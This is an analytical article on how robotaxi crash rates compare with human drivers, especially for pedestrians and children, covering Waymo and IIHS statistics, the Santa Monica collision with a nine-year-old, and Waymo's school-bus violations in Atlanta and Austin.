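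The human and robotaxi miles also have to be driven in similar conditions. Freeways have almost no pedestrians, so including freeway miles in the human benchmark would lower its pedestrian crash rate and make a fleet confined to city streets look worse. Crash rates also vary widely by city. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo (2023) listed hours of operation among the conditions a fair comparison should account for, along with road type, pedestrian density and weather.

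As a hypothetical example of mismatched hours, suppose human drivers in a city drive 80 percent of their miles by day and 20 percent at night, while a robotaxi service there runs only at night.

| | Humans by day | Humans at night | Humans, all day | Night-only robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles | 3 | 6 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Collisions with young children per 100 million miles | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 4 |

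The robotaxis have 25 percent more injury crashes than the all-day benchmark for human drivers, but 25 percent fewer than people driving at the same hours. The all-day benchmark makes the robotaxis look worse on injury crashes overall, but better on crashes with young children. By that benchmark, they seem to hit 52 percent fewer young children than human drivers do, but they hit twice as many as humans driving at night. The operator could publish the 52 percent figure, which would be accurate but misleading.

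### Waymo's figures

The main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers comes largely from Waymo's own researchers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) sorted the crashes from 56.7 million driverless miles into eleven types. They found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

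Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million driverless miles driven through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table shows the number of injury crashes Waymo would expect from human drivers over that distance and the number its cars had, regardless of fault.

| Injury crashes involving | Expected from humans | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
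| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Waymo had seven pedestrian injury crashes, or one every 39 million miles. The benchmark for human drivers over the same distance is 93, or one every 2.9 million miles. Seven is a small count, and chance could have made it higher or lower. If the benchmark is right, the standard calculation for rare events gives a 95 percent interval of about 84 to 97 percent fewer crashes for Waymo than for human drivers.

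The result depends little on how Waymo treats unreported crashes. Police never hear of about 32 percent of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human count to compensate. Without that correction, the benchmark for pedestrians would fall from 93 crashes to about 63, and Waymo would still have 89 percent fewer.

Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for place by dividing its service areas into small cells and giving most weight to the human crash rate in the cells where its cars drive most. It does not adjust for time of day, because the government's mileage data are annual averages. Waymo acknowledges that crash rates are generally higher late at night. If its cars do a larger share of their driving at night than human drivers do, the benchmark for crashes overall is probably too low and understates Waymo's advantage. For collisions with young children, the benchmark could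 instead be too high and overstate that advantage, as in the invented example.

Waymo compares its crash record with that of human drivers in the same areas, but it does not match routes or hours. Press accounts sometimes miss this, as when Quartz (2026) described the human drivers as traveling identical routes during the same timeframe.

Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. If a robotaxi frightened a child into falling off a bicycle without making contact, the fall would not appear in these figures. Waymo excludes such cases because police data do not count untouched vehicles either. This is reasonable for a comparison, but it leaves out some harm caused by both robotaxis and human drivers.

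### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar overall result by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the federal reports of crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Many described contact too slight for a human driver to call the police. They read the narratives and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of 736 incidents.

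Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the crashes the study counted, over about 50 million miles. That rate was 68 percent lower than the rate for human drivers on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas (interval 60 to 75 percent). One of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian. The estimated rate of pedestrian crashes was 76 percent lower than the human rate, but the interval ran from 97 percent lower to 69 percent higher, so the study could not show that Waymo's cars hit pedestrians less often.

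The two studies give very different crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. The middle row of this table leaves out Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, a correction that Teoh and colleagues did not use.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Phoenix | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark | 1.95 | 6.71 |
| Waymo's benchmark, uncorrected | 1.33 | 4.56 |
| IIHS benchmark | 1.33 | 1.27 |

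The IIHS and Waymo benchmarks agree in Phoenix, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high, probably because IIHS used the whole urbanized area, while Waymo gave extra weight to the dense districts where its cars drove. Waymo's approach is better in principle, since robotaxis that drive downtown should be compared with downtown traffic, not suburban traffic. But a large part of the advantage Waymo reports in San Francisco depends on this statistical adjustment.

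Waymo still has fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers under the harsher benchmark. IIHS counted 18,723 pedestrian crashes by human drivers in 222 billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 23 over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, while Waymo had seven. That is roughly 69 percent fewer, with an interval of about 37 to 88 percent. The IIHS figure covers different years and includes pedestrian crashes without injuries, which should raise the human rate and favor Waymo in the comparison. But it leaves out unreported crashes, which lowers the human rate.

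IIHS found that 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of the human drivers' crashes, but it also did not match the two groups by hour. Waymo's cars may simply drive more at night, or their driving may worsen more in the dark than human drivers' does. Determining which would require the miles each group drove at each hour, and those figures were not available for either group.

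Teoh and colleagues point out that the human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not make a fleet safe. At 1 a.m., when more drivers are drunk, a robotaxi could crash less often than the average human driver and still crash more often than a sober one.

Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) concludes "We Don't Know". That is too skeptical about Waymo's injury crashes in the cities where it has driven longest, because two methods with different assumptions agree on the direction of the difference from human drivers. The conclusion is fair for every other robotaxi company, and for deaths in Waymo crashes, which Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare.

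### What crash reports leave out

Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, even a scraped bumper. An amendment that month raised the threshold for property damage closer to the one police use, so a later fall in total reports could come from the rule change instead of better driving. Injury counts are more reliable because companies have to report every crash in which anyone claims an injury.

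Companies write the crash narratives themselves, and their wording can mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort 2,450 incidents from all operators into standard crash types. In 26 crashes, the coded damage showed the automated car had struck the other party. The model, which was given only the narratives, classified seven of them that way, because its output tended to follow the company's account of who hit whom.

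Narratives also omit facts. Jang found at least 18 injury crashes, out of 241, whose narratives did not mention the injury. Only the narrative can show that the injured person was a child, so a search of the narratives would give only a minimum count of injured children, even before allowing for the narratives that companies redact.

Companies record driverless operation differently in these files. When nobody is in the driver's seat, Waymo enters "none" for the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only "none" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company, and might mistake the result for a finding about driverless cars in general.

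Jang's study compares the mix of crash types instead of their frequency, so it needed no mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle only 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. Human drivers strike and are struck equally often. This is good evidence that automated cars seldom rear-end other vehicles, but a fleet with the same ratio could still hit many pedestrians.

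Near misses would supply far more evidence than collisions, but outsiders had trouble reporting them. In late 2023, NHTSA's complaint form required a vehicle identification number, which is usually printed inside the door frame, so a parent on a crosswalk could not have provided it. A San Francisco transport official described the problem in emails obtained by 404 Media. NHTSA was then working on a form that did not require the number.

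### Dawn and dusk

An earlier study, *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated or driver-assistance systems with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in California. It matched crashes that happened under similar conditions. The automated group did better in most conditions, but its odds of a crash were 5.25 times those of the human-driven group at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times when turning.

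A weakness in detecting pedestrians is more dangerous to children at dusk than at midnight, because dusk in winter falls in the afternoon, when many children are still outside and robotaxis are on the road. Cruise's hours of 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. excluded dusk all year.

The high crash rate at dusk is weak evidence about robotaxis. As heise online's *Study* reported, the data combined Level 4 vehicles with Level 2 vehicles, which a person supervises. The rate might therefore reflect drivers who trusted lane-keeping software too much. The automated-vehicle data also included minor contacts that would never have reached the police, while the data on human drivers came from police records.

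Test cars would also have more crashes at dusk if they did more of their driving then than ordinary cars did, even if they were no worse at driving in that light. Abdel-Aty and Ding recognized in their supplement that crash rates per distance traveled were crucial to the study. If poor light was the cause, lidar should largely remove the problem, so the result is a good reason for operators to publish miles and crashes for dawn and dusk separately.

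### Cruise, Zoox, Tesla and the Chinese fleets

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars had more crashes per million miles in San Francisco than Waymo's, though the comparison is rough. It covered about a million driverless miles from Waymo, half a million from Cruise's pilot service and a quarter million from Cruise's commercial service. Cruise's permit restricted the commercial service to nights until August 2023, so most of its commercial miles in the study were probably driven at night. The comparison does not separate the effect of operating hours, which could have raised or lowered Cruise's rate relative to Waymo's.

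IIHS judged that two of Cruise's 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation involved pedestrians. It could not calculate a rate because it lacked mileage broken down by place and year. Zoox had ten reportable or possibly reportable crashes between 2021 and 2024 and also had no usable mileage data.

A fleet with few recorded crashes can still have serious faults, because such faults can appear in collisions that cause little harm. In May 2025 a Zoox car in San Francisco braked at an intersection, and an electric scooter rider ran into it and fell beside it. The car began to move again while the rider was on the ground. It did not touch the rider a second time, and Zoox recalled its software. The crash would add little to an injury count, but the error resembles the one that made Cruise's October 2023 crash much worse.

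Tesla's pedestrian safety is hard to judge because the company is secretive and its cars have driven relatively few autonomous miles. It has announced 10 million, which may include supervised driving. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 3.4 pedestrian injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate, or fewer than one at the IIHS rate. Even if all the miles were driverless and no Tesla had injured a pedestrian, that record would be only just enough to show that Tesla was better than human drivers on Waymo's benchmark, and far from enough at the IIHS rate.

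Baidu and other Chinese operators do not have to report crashes in China to NHTSA, so none of these American comparisons includes them. To compare their safety with that of human drivers, an outsider would need their mileage, a count of injuries, and a benchmark for drivers in the same Chinese districts.

### Age, wheelchairs and the hour

None of these comparisons gives a separate crash rate for children, wheelchair users or any part of the day. Waymo's published totals don't show how many of its seven pedestrian crashes involved children. One of the seven was probably the January 2026 crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old, since the child had minor injuries and the data run through June.

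Much of the information needed to compare how often robotaxis and human drivers injure children already exists. Police reports generally record the time of a crash and the ages of the people injured, which would give the count for human drivers. Waymo already requests police reports on its most serious crashes, and it could publish an age band for everyone its cars have injured without identifying them. Those ages would be enough for a rough comparison of child injuries per mile.

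A comparison by hour is harder because it would require Waymo's miles for each hour, which the company almost certainly has, and human miles for each hour on the same kinds of street, which the annual government estimates do not provide. Traffic counters or location data from connected cars could fill part of that gap.

National statistics do not count wheelchair users as pedestrians, so crash reports for both robotaxis and human drivers would have to note whether the person used a wheelchair, a walker or a white cane. There would probably still be too few cases to calculate a rate for any one city, and researchers would learn more from reading each case.

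### What a clean record can prove

When a fleet has had no collisions of a certain kind, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit on how common they could still be. If such collisions happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3. After N miles without one, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/N.

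Cruise estimated that one of its cars might hit a child every 300 million miles. To confirm this from its driving record alone, Cruise would have had to drive about 900 million miles without hitting a child. It reached its first million driverless miles in February 2023 (Cruise, 2023). GM Authority's *Cruise Traveled 2 Million Driverless Miles In California In 2023* (2024) put the total at up to 5 million by late October, when the company stopped driverless service. That is about half of 1 percent of the distance needed.

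Cruise's record of five million miles without hitting a child shows only that its rate was probably below one child every 1.7 million miles, a limit 180 times the rate Cruise estimated. If the true rate had been one child every 5 million miles, or 60 times the estimate, Cruise would still have had a 37 percent chance of hitting no children over that distance. The record was therefore almost no evidence for the estimate, though the estimate may have been right, since Cruise could have based it on near misses and simulation.

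Waymo has driven more than 50 times as far as Cruise did, and it adds roughly 50 million miles every three months. At that pace it would pass 900 million in about three years. But the rule of three no longer applies to Waymo, because one of its cars has hit a child, which raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7. If the child in Santa Monica was the only one, Waymo's 271.3 million miles show that its cars probably hit a child less than once every 57 million miles. That is a much stronger result than Cruise could have offered, but it isn't enough to confirm Cruise's figure for Waymo's cars.

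Robotaxi fleets have driven too few miles to be judged on child pedestrian deaths. In 2024, 172 children aged 14 or younger died as pedestrians in the United States, roughly one for every 19 billion miles of driving. A fleet would need to drive more than 50 billion miles without such a death to show that it was safer than the average driver.

For injuries, Waymo may already have driven enough miles to show whether its cars injure children less often than human drivers do. If one in ten of the pedestrians in its human benchmark were children, human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes involving children over the same distance. Three or fewer children among Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes would then be good evidence that its cars injure children less often. If the share were one in twenty, the benchmark would be between four and five, and even one child among the seven would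 leave the result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The answer depends on the children's share of the human crashes and the ages of the people in Waymo's seven, and Waymo's published tables include neither.

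## The Santa Monica collision and the Austin school buses

Waymo's crash totals do not include people's ages, but federal investigators have described one of its collisions with a child in enough detail to work out roughly what went wrong. They have also spent more than a year investigating Waymo cars for driving past school buses while children are getting on or off. The collision and the best-documented bus incident both happened around the start of the school day, when a night-only service would not have been running.

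### The collision on 24th Street

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives the fullest account so far and draws on video from a school security camera and the car. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school on Pearl Street. It then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 miles per hour, on a dry road in clear weather.

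Five cars were lined up in the opposite lane for the stop sign at Pearl Street. The girl got out of the last car through its right rear door, moved toward the front of the car and hurried into the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Suburban stood between her and the Waymo until she came out of the gap. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right front headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

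She came from the car's left and it hit her with its right front corner, so she had already crossed most of its width. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, it would probably have missed her even without stopping.

When NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the crash, it described the Suburban as double-parked, and most press reports repeated this. The NTSB describes a queue of cars with their drivers waiting outside the school. At 8:30, such a queue probably has children in it who are about to get out, so it was a clearer warning than a double-parked car, which may be empty.

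The crash happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph school zone. At the braking rate assumed in earlier examples, the car would have begun braking about 12 feet before impact, so it would have been going 17 mph within 28 feet of leaving the slower zone. It could have accelerated lightly from 15 mph after the sign, or it could have been over the limit inside the slower zone. The NTSB gives no speed for that stretch, and NHTSA has said it will examine whether the car kept to posted limits.

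NHTSA is also examining what the car did after the impact, which was the worst part of Cruise's October 2023 crash. The Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until the police arrived. On this evidence, Waymo handled the aftermath much better than Cruise did.

### What 15 miles per hour would have changed

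Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If both braked equally hard from 17, the modeled driver started braking about three tenths of a second later than the car. That difference is plausible and could easily affect how badly a nine-year-old is hurt.

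The comparison takes the speed of 17 mph as given, but the car's speed was also a choice. By the stopping-distance formula, steady braking reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount every foot. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253. A car braking equally hard from the same point at 15 mph would have needed a reduction of only 15² = 225, so it would have stopped about a foot short of her.

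This assumes that the slower car was in the same place when the girl appeared, braked from the same point and just as hard, and that she ran the same way. The result is also sensitive to rounding. If the car had been doing 16, the difference between the squared speeds would be 220, and a car starting at 15 would have hit her at about 2 miles per hour. But the calculation slightly understates the benefit of the lower speed, because a car doing 15 covers less ground before its brakes take hold, and "under 6" means the real car lost at least as much speed as the calculation assumes.

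| Speed when the girl appeared | Outcome with the same braking |
|---|---|
| 25 mph (the posted limit) | Hits her at about 19 mph |
| 20 mph | Hits her at about 12 mph |
| 17 mph (the Waymo) | Hits her at just under 6 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops about a foot short |

The table supports both Waymo and its critics. A driver going the legal 25 mph and reacting as quickly as the car did would have hit the girl more than three times as fast as the Waymo did. So 17 mph was fairly cautious by the standard of the speed limit, but it was still too fast for passing a gap in a line of cars outside a school.

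In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of drop-off or by taking another route. He added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. A simple calculation supports his point about speed. If the Waymo needed half a second to start braking and an attentive human needed eight tenths, the human would still have stopped in time from 13 miles per hour. The car had a reason to be at the school while it was carrying a passenger there, but it was empty by the time of the crash and might have left another way.

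Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wanted Waymo to release the video, partly to show what the child was doing before she emerged. The NTSB has since described this in writing. Some critics in Santa Monica called for Waymo to suspend service, while the advocacy group Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets expressed relief as well as concern, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*.

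NHTSA's investigation focuses on caution rather than detection. The agency is also asking how Waymo intends its cars to behave in "school zones and neighboring areas". The neighboring areas matter here because the car was 40 feet past the 15-mile-per-hour sign but still surrounded by the conditions the sign was meant for. Neither agency has announced a result, and the NTSB still listed the crash as under investigation in September 2026.

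If Waymo's account is right, the car detected the girl as early as any sensor could have, and even perfect recognition of children would not have helped. The car's mistake was driving past the queue at 17 mph.

The public version of Waymo's crash report is much less informative than the NTSB's account. In the copy on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the summary lists the speed as 6 miles per hour, and the narrative begins by describing a collision "involving a pedestrian".

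### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

When an American school bus stops to pick up or drop off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm on the driver's side. All 50 states require traffic in both directions to stop for it on a two-lane road without a median (Blad 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The rule exists largely because children cross in front of the bus, where other drivers cannot see them.

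On 22 September 2025, in Atlanta, a Waymo with no safety driver came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then swerved around the front of the bus and drove off along its left side. It passed the arm that keeps children from walking too close to the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and then the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from the news and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

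*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025, explains why its cars could drive on after stopping for a school bus. The cars have features to keep them from blocking public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus might calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

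So these cars had detected the bus and begun to yield to it. The fault was in how the software ranked two rules, one against obstructing a bus and one against passing it. The update gave priority to staying stopped. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault and knew of no collisions caused by it.

Waymo's explanation may not cover every incident. The company dates the behavior to the August release, which most of its cars received in mid-September. But Atlanta's schools told Blad in January that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of the nine happened before the release, something else caused it.

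The Austin Independent School District had a larger count, because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars. Its lawyers' letter to Waymo of 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that its updates were in place. In one of them, a Waymo drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

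The five incidents may reflect less badly on Waymo than the letter's timing suggests, because the update did not reach the last cars until 17 November and some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. Waymo had told the district that the problem was solved before it was. Later incidents are harder to excuse. Blad reports that on 19 December a Waymo moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus, and by late January Austin's count had reached 23.

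### The wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

The NTSB has reconstructed one of these later incidents. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a road with two through lanes each way and no median. An empty Waymo coming from the other direction was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars driven by people then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. The car behind it followed. In total, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, five of them with human drivers. There were no collisions.

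The Waymo behaved better than every other vehicle in the account until the agent it had asked for help wrongly answered "No". The NTSB does not explain the error. The video may have been poor, or the agent may have seen other cars driving past and concluded that the signals were off. Either way, changing how the car ranks its rules could not have prevented this incident, because the car had stayed stopped until it received the answer.

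The design of the exchange deserves as much attention as the agent. The software's uncertainty about the signals was a sensible reason to consult an agent, but one word from hundreds of miles away was enough to override a correct stop. The car could have waited for a second person to confirm, or for the bus to move. Waiting delays a robotaxi by perhaps a minute, whereas driving on by mistake may put it in the path of a child. Five weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what part remote assistance played around stopped buses and by what criteria an agent could send a car past one.

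### Did the recall work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query, a review of whether a recall has fixed the fault. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA will look for the causes of the incidents that followed the fix, according to the Reuters story *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* in Claims Journal (2026). NHTSA wrote in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo completed the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the agency marked the total as confidential.

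Without a total, "a majority" is hard to interpret, and the published counts do not agree with one another.

| Source | Date of count | Austin | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin ISD | 20 November 2025 | 19 | |
| Blad | Late January 2026 | 23 | 9 |
| Claims Journal | 9 November 2026 | 19 | 6 |
| Bot Mutiny, from NHTSA's filing | 6 November 2026 | 8 citations | |

Reuters probably repeated the older numbers, since its figure of 19 matches the district's letter. By Austin's count, most of the violations, at least 14 of 23, happened before Waymo began installing the update. The majority NHTSA reported must therefore include many incidents from after January, from other cities or from Waymo's own records.

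The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even with a majority of them coming after it. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the rollout, and nearly a year between the end of the rollout and the query. If incidents had fallen to half their earlier weekly rate, most would still have come after the fix. Austin's rate appears to have fallen by about that much or more. The city had four violations between 20 November and late January, over six or seven weeks of school, or about 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 before. That is an improvement, but a school district would expect a larger one when a company announces that a fault is fixed.

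Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no school-bus citations since March. St-Pierre (2026) also reports this statement in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. If it is true, a later change may have worked where the first did not. But citations don't capture every incident. Waymo's own recall report lists a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus on 22 September 2025 and then drove on, and nobody issued a citation.

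On 30 November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, among other faults (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). This looks similar to the behavior NHTSA has been investigating around school buses, where a car stops correctly and then sets off too soon, though the causes may be unrelated.

### The school-hours demand

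In its letter of 20 November 2025, Austin's school district also demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company had made deeper changes to the software and could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. The district wanted an answer the same day. Under Texas law, it could request this operating limit but not impose it. Atlanta's schools also asked Waymo not to offer rides during pickup and drop-off.

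NHTSA questioned Waymo without taking sides. Four days after the letter, Tanya Topka, who heads the agency's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving in those hours or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In December the agency asked how an incident could lead Waymo to ground cars, restrict their operation or change their operational design domain.

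In early December, Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were enough, but said it would file a recall (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, conceded to NPR that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Michigan Public (2025)). In January, after more violations, he argued that Waymo's cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, had not hit anyone in the incidents in question, and were better around buses than human drivers.

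The claim about human drivers is plausible. Blad cites an estimate, based on surveys, that drivers illegally pass American school buses 42 million times a year. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so that is about 13 illegal passes per million miles, and human drivers would commit 19 in about 1.5 million miles. Waymo was driving around two million miles a week nationally, or some 26 million in the period the letter covers. If more than about 6 percent of those miles were in Austin, its cars passed buses less often per mile than human drivers do. The estimate is rough, and the cameras may have missed some Waymos, but it shows that banning robotaxis during school hours would not necessarily have made bus stops safer, because some of the riders would have traveled in cars driven by people. On East Oltorf Street, five out of six offenders were people.

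The lack of collisions is a much weaker argument. By the rule of three, 23 passes without a collision show only that the risk per pass was probably below about 13 percent, and a risk far smaller than that would be intolerable. Waymo also noted in its recall report that the cars' sensors kept working as they passed the buses, so the cars could still have detected and avoided a child. But in Santa Monica the sensors worked and the car braked at once, and it still hit the girl because a Suburban, which is smaller than a school bus, had hidden her until the last moment.

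Waymo has also accepted operating limits for other defects. In the spring of 2026, because its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits until it had a permanent fix, according to NHTSA's recall notice. It also restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed construction zones (NHTSA). The recall report for the school bus defect mentions no interim limit for the weeks in October when Waymo's engineers had found the cause but the cars were still running the old software. Waymo could fairly argue that December was different, because it had already updated every car by the time it refused Austin's request, whereas it had no fix yet for the other defects when it limited service.

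Cost probably mattered too. The district's hours total eight hours and ten minutes, about a third of the day on every school day, and include both rush hours. A robotaxi company loses fewer fares by avoiding rain and freeways.

On balance the district had good reason to ask for a suspension in November, since it had just seen one assurance fail and the hazard was limited to set hours, when the cars could be kept off the road. But its condition for lifting the suspension was unworkable, because no company can guarantee that its cars will always obey a law. A suspension until Waymo had gone, say, six weeks without a violation in tests around buses with a person at the wheel would have been easier to defend and harder to refuse. The events of 19 December and 12 January showed that Waymo's confidence was misplaced. There were also narrower options. The district could have shared its routes and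 timetables so that Waymo's cars could avoid most stops, and Waymo could have barred remote agents from sending a car past a bus.

Had Waymo agreed, its cars would have disappeared from Austin whenever children traveled to and from school. Children would have been the reason for the limit, but the known faults lay in how the software ranked two traffic rules and in a wrong answer from Michigan, neither of which involved detecting a child. Observers would probably still have inferred that the cars could not cope with children, since even the kind of limit most clearly tied to children does not show which part of the system needs fixing.

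The same hours in Santa Monica would have included 8:30 a.m., when the collision on 24th Street happened. The Waymo would not have been there, although its passenger might have come to the school in another car.

### Tesla and the school zones

On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received the petition accusing Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers 2026 Model Ys and Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. The evidence so far is three videos from social media. NHTSA counts four incidents, probably the three videos and the petition itself, and no crashes or injuries.

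The petition is at a much earlier stage than either Waymo case. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving a petition to grant or deny it, so a decision is due around 21 January 2027 (Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Lambert doubts that the 1,000 vehicles in the agency's estimate are all in service, because volunteers tracking the fleet in June had counted only a few dozen. He suspects that the figure comes from Texas registrations. If he is right, the three videos would be more worrying because they came from a smaller fleet.

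A car could speed in a school zone for two reasons. School zone limits often apply only at certain hours or while a beacon is flashing, so a car that misses the sign or beacon will drive at the ordinary limit without registering a violation. Or the car may detect the correct limit and exceed it, perhaps to keep up with traffic. A Belgian safety group found that Tesla's supervised driving system often misreads speed limits, according to a headline in Claims Journal, which makes the first cause believable, though that system is a different product.

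Videos taken from a passenger seat or the sidewalk cannot settle this, but the car's logs probably could, if they record the speed limit it was using at each moment. If the logs show the ordinary limit, the car misread the rule; if they show the school limit, it exceeded that limit despite having the right one. Either way, the speeding is dangerous even if the car detects every child. By the Santa Monica arithmetic, a car doing 25 miles per hour instead of 17 when a child steps out hits her at 19 instead of 6, even if it detects her just as quickly.
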